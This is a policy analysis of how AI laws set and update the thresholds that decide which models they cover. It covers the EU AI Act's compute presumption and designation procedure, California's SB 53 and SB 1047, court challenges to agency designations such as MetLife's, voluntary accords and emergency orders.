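Suppose one developer trains a disappointing general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another trains a model with 5 × 10^24 that is excellent at hacking. An automatic threshold of 10^26 covers the first and exempts the second. If the threshold only creates a presumption, the first developer can argue that it should be exempt, but the second is still not covered. Officials can cover the hacking model against its developer's wishes only through designation or an individual order, and they first have to find out about it.

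### The EU procedure, step by step

The EU AI Act combines a presumption with designation. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. Article 52 sets out the procedure that follows.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that decides on March 1 to do a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations has until March 15, even if the run starts in May. A developer may have to notify the Commission even if it never releases the model publicly, because the act may still cover such models, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

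The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the argument lacks sufficient support, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It can also designate a model that the provider should have reported but did not.

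A provider can ask the Commission to reassess its designation once six months have passed, but it must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It consults national experts and adopts the new figure. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. Changing the AI Act itself would need the approval of both.

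Article 52 allows reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. It does not expressly provide a way to remove a model that is covered because of its training compute and later falls far behind. The presumption will continue to apply to Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, unless the Commission raises the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 by delegated act would remove the presumption for that model and every other model between the old and new thresholds, including any that are still dangerous. The Commission would then have to designate the dangerous ones individually.

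### The dispute over 10^25

Critics of the European threshold say that it reflects the technology of 2023, when a training run of 10^25 operations was close to the largest anyone had done. Erben and colleagues proposed raising it to 10^26. One argument for keeping it at 10^25 is that the models below it are more capable than they were in 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how the EU balances adaptability against legal predictability. A company that has hired staff to comply with the current threshold has some reason to want it unchanged, while a company slightly above it would benefit if it were raised.

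By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had changed the number. It has concentrated on enforcement. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing their replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the act could keep pace with new developments and pointed to the advice of its scientific panel of 60 experts.

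Some of the act's supporters want the Commission to narrow its attention without changing the threshold. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, says regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission can do this immediately, without a delegated act. But a smaller provider above 10^25 would still have the full legal duties and could not be sure that officials would keep ignoring it.

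### California has a schedule but no power to change the number

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made to meet opponents' objections. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature annual recommendations instead, and only a new law can change the definitions.

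According to the committee, the department can recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as new numerical thresholds. But the department's usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects, which is different from judging whether a model could help build a weapon. The consultation that the statute requires partly makes up for this.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as an answer to scope creep, the gradual growth in the number of covered developers as more models pass a fixed compute threshold. The law firm describes the act as "designed to evolve", but the act guarantees only that the legislature will receive advice.

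The process is also slow. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature acted on the report in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on January 1, 2028, nineteen months after the comments closed. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, the computation needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 14 in that time. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

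The department's report did not appear to have been published by late November 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, showed no filing in August.

A different state report did appear in November. The Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models. Public accounts differ on which developers the standards would bind. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on the Anadolu news agency, refers to major developers of advanced models. If a bill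 follows, its drafters will have to choose between the two scopes. The first would cover thousands of companies that SB 53 exempts. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The EU and California have opposite weaknesses in how they update their thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold within months, but Article 51 tells it to do so "when necessary" and sets no date. California's department must consider every year whether the threshold should change, but it has no power to change it.

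### How much discretion an agency should have

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares definitions in statutes with definitions that an agency writes under a statute. A statute is harder to pass and therefore to update, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is less open to challenge in court. An agency can gather more expertise than a legislature that must deal with hundreds of other subjects. It can also change its rules more easily, though not always quickly.

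A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments, answer them, publish the final version and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House review typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline when it writes the law.

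Agencies' definitions became easier to challenge in court in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Federal law let the Department of Energy regulate "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better.

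The same could happen with "frontier model". Suppose Congress lets an agency set the technical conditions for that term, and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of system reaches the same capabilities with far less compute, and the agency adds a capability test. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. Developers could argue that the new test is such a decision and that Congress never clearly authorised it.

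A legislature can reduce this risk by putting an initial number in the statute and expressly allowing an agency to change it. SB 1047 would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set its compute thresholds from 2027, with the original figure staying in force until the agency acted. Arnold and Bernardo write that the bill's final draft had no mechanism for updating apart from an inflation adjustment. That is true of the $100 million cost test, which only a new statute could have changed in substance, but under the bill's text it is not true of the compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as the number, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

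Opponents of agency discretion worry that an agency could lower a threshold meant for a few laboratories until it covered ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo agree that this fear is reasonable, and suggest that the statute state its purpose and limit how the threshold can later be changed. For example, updates could cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field, or that substantially increase a named risk. They also recommend reviewing the threshold at fixed intervals, so that companies know when it might change, and giving the agency enough money and expert staff to do the work. With limits like these, the attorney general's power in SB 53 would have been much less alarming to companies, although it would have been better to give that power to a technical agency.

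### How MetLife escaped designation

Courts have tested the use of discretion in American financial regulation. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council could place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It first filtered companies by numerical thresholds, starting with $50 billion in assets, then judged them on a long list of factors. In 2013 and 2014 it designated GE Capital and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife for this supervision.

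MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, mainly because of how the council had reached its decision. The council had said in its published guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress, considered only the consequences, and did not admit that it had changed its approach. It also assumed that MetLife's failure would seriously damage other firms, without properly estimating their losses, and refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but the case ended in 2018 without a ruling from the higher court.

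MetLife won because the regulator had departed from its own guidance, not because the judge found the company safe. An AI regulator could lose in the same way over a dangerous model. If it said in its guidance that it would estimate how likely criminals are to obtain a model, but then designated a laboratory by assuming they already had it, the laboratory could win even if its model could disable a power grid.

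An AI statute should specify what the regulator must prove to designate a developer. Koessler and colleagues consider numerical estimates of AI risk unreliable, so a law that required such an estimate might never produce a designation that survived in court. Designations would be much easier to defend if the law allowed them on test results alone and said whether the regulator must weigh the developer's costs.

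One district judge's ruling does not show that designation usually fails. The other three companies did not sue, and the EU's General Court upheld the Commission against ByteDance and Zalando. But both of those cases rested on numbers in the legislation, which gave the companies less to attack. The General Court also rejected Amazon's challenge to one of those numbers.

### Six signatures and one order

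On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it has no threshold to litigate and did not require anyone to count operations or users.

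Governments can secure voluntary commitments within weeks, and this may work well for companies that already intended to do most of what the accord requires. But it covers only companies that the government invites and that are willing to sign. DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence did not sign. The accord is also legally unenforceable, so a signatory could drop an inconvenient audit and lose little except its reputation and the government's goodwill.

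The June order, by contrast, was compulsory, immediate and aimed at a single company, Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department banned foreign access under its export-control powers, which it had never used on frontier models, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it disabled access worldwide. The government let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 after two weeks, shortly before it lifted the controls.

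The government issued the order because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic did not consider serious enough to justify it. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, points out that no AI model has been immune to this kind of bypass. If that was the test, every leading developer would meet it, yet only Anthropic received the order. Albergotti also raises the possibility that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether such an order is justified or retaliatory.

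The dispute also harmed people who had no part in it. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams lost access.

Still, some power of this kind is useful, because no threshold will identify every dangerous model in advance and rulemaking takes longer than 90 minutes. California's November recommendations show how a law could limit this power. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to use the least restrictive effective measure. According to UA.News, the order would take effect at once, the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to withdraw it once the danger had passed. The state cannot use this power unless the legislature enacts it.

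### Indexing, expiry and leaving coverage

An indexed threshold changes automatically by a formula. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation each year, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. SB 53's definition has no such adjustment, so if prices rise by 3% a year, its $500 million threshold will lose about 14% of its real value in five years.

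Indexing a compute threshold is harder, because whether it should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. Suppose a law takes effect in January 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold while the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading developers would raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, while one that wants to cover a fixed level of ability would lower it.

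| January | Fixed threshold | Raised with the largest runs | Lowered with the cost of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

One developer finishes a model in January 2027 using 2 × 10^26 operations. Another finishes an almost equally capable one in January 2029 using 2 × 10^25. In 2029 the fixed threshold covers only the older model, the rising one covers neither, and the falling one covers both.

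A formula can also go wrong if the trend behind it changes, so it needs a scheduled review. An early version of SB 1047 instead covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This definition would have updated automatically, but each developer would have had to judge whether a new model met it. *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency could have been sued for publishing yearly equivalents of the 2024 figure to help developers, unless the statute expressly allowed it.

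An expiry date puts more pressure on officials than a review does. Suppose the fixed threshold in the example expires at the end of 2028 and the agency has not set a new one by then. If the duties expire with it, both models become exempt, and companies that want the exemption need only delay the agency's work. If the old number continues, as it would have under SB 1047, the older model stays covered. If the falling formula replaces it, both are covered, and developers who dislike the formula have a reason to help the agency finish on time. Switching to the formula seems best where missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one.

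A law also needs rules for when coverage ends. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has fallen out of use, or if months of deployment have passed without it materially contributing to the risk in question. The exemption could be automatic or need a regulator's approval, and could be temporary or permanent.

A clean record is good evidence about frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, but weak evidence about rare ones. If a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, it has about a 99.5% chance of completing its first six months without doing so. A rule that exempted models after six clean months would therefore exempt nearly every model with that level of risk.

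The case for release is clearer in finance. The Financial Stability Oversight Council must review its designations every year, and in 2016 it released GE Capital, which had sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and come to rely much less on short-term borrowing. These changes removed most of what had made the company dangerous. For an AI model, a comparable change would be the deletion of every copy of its weights, or better defences against the attacks it makes possible.

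Duties could therefore end at different times. If the first developer in the example withdraws its model from sale in 2029, it no longer needs to report on how customers use it. But someone could still steal the weights, so the developer's security duties should continue until it deletes them or shows a regulator that the model's abilities no longer pose a serious threat.
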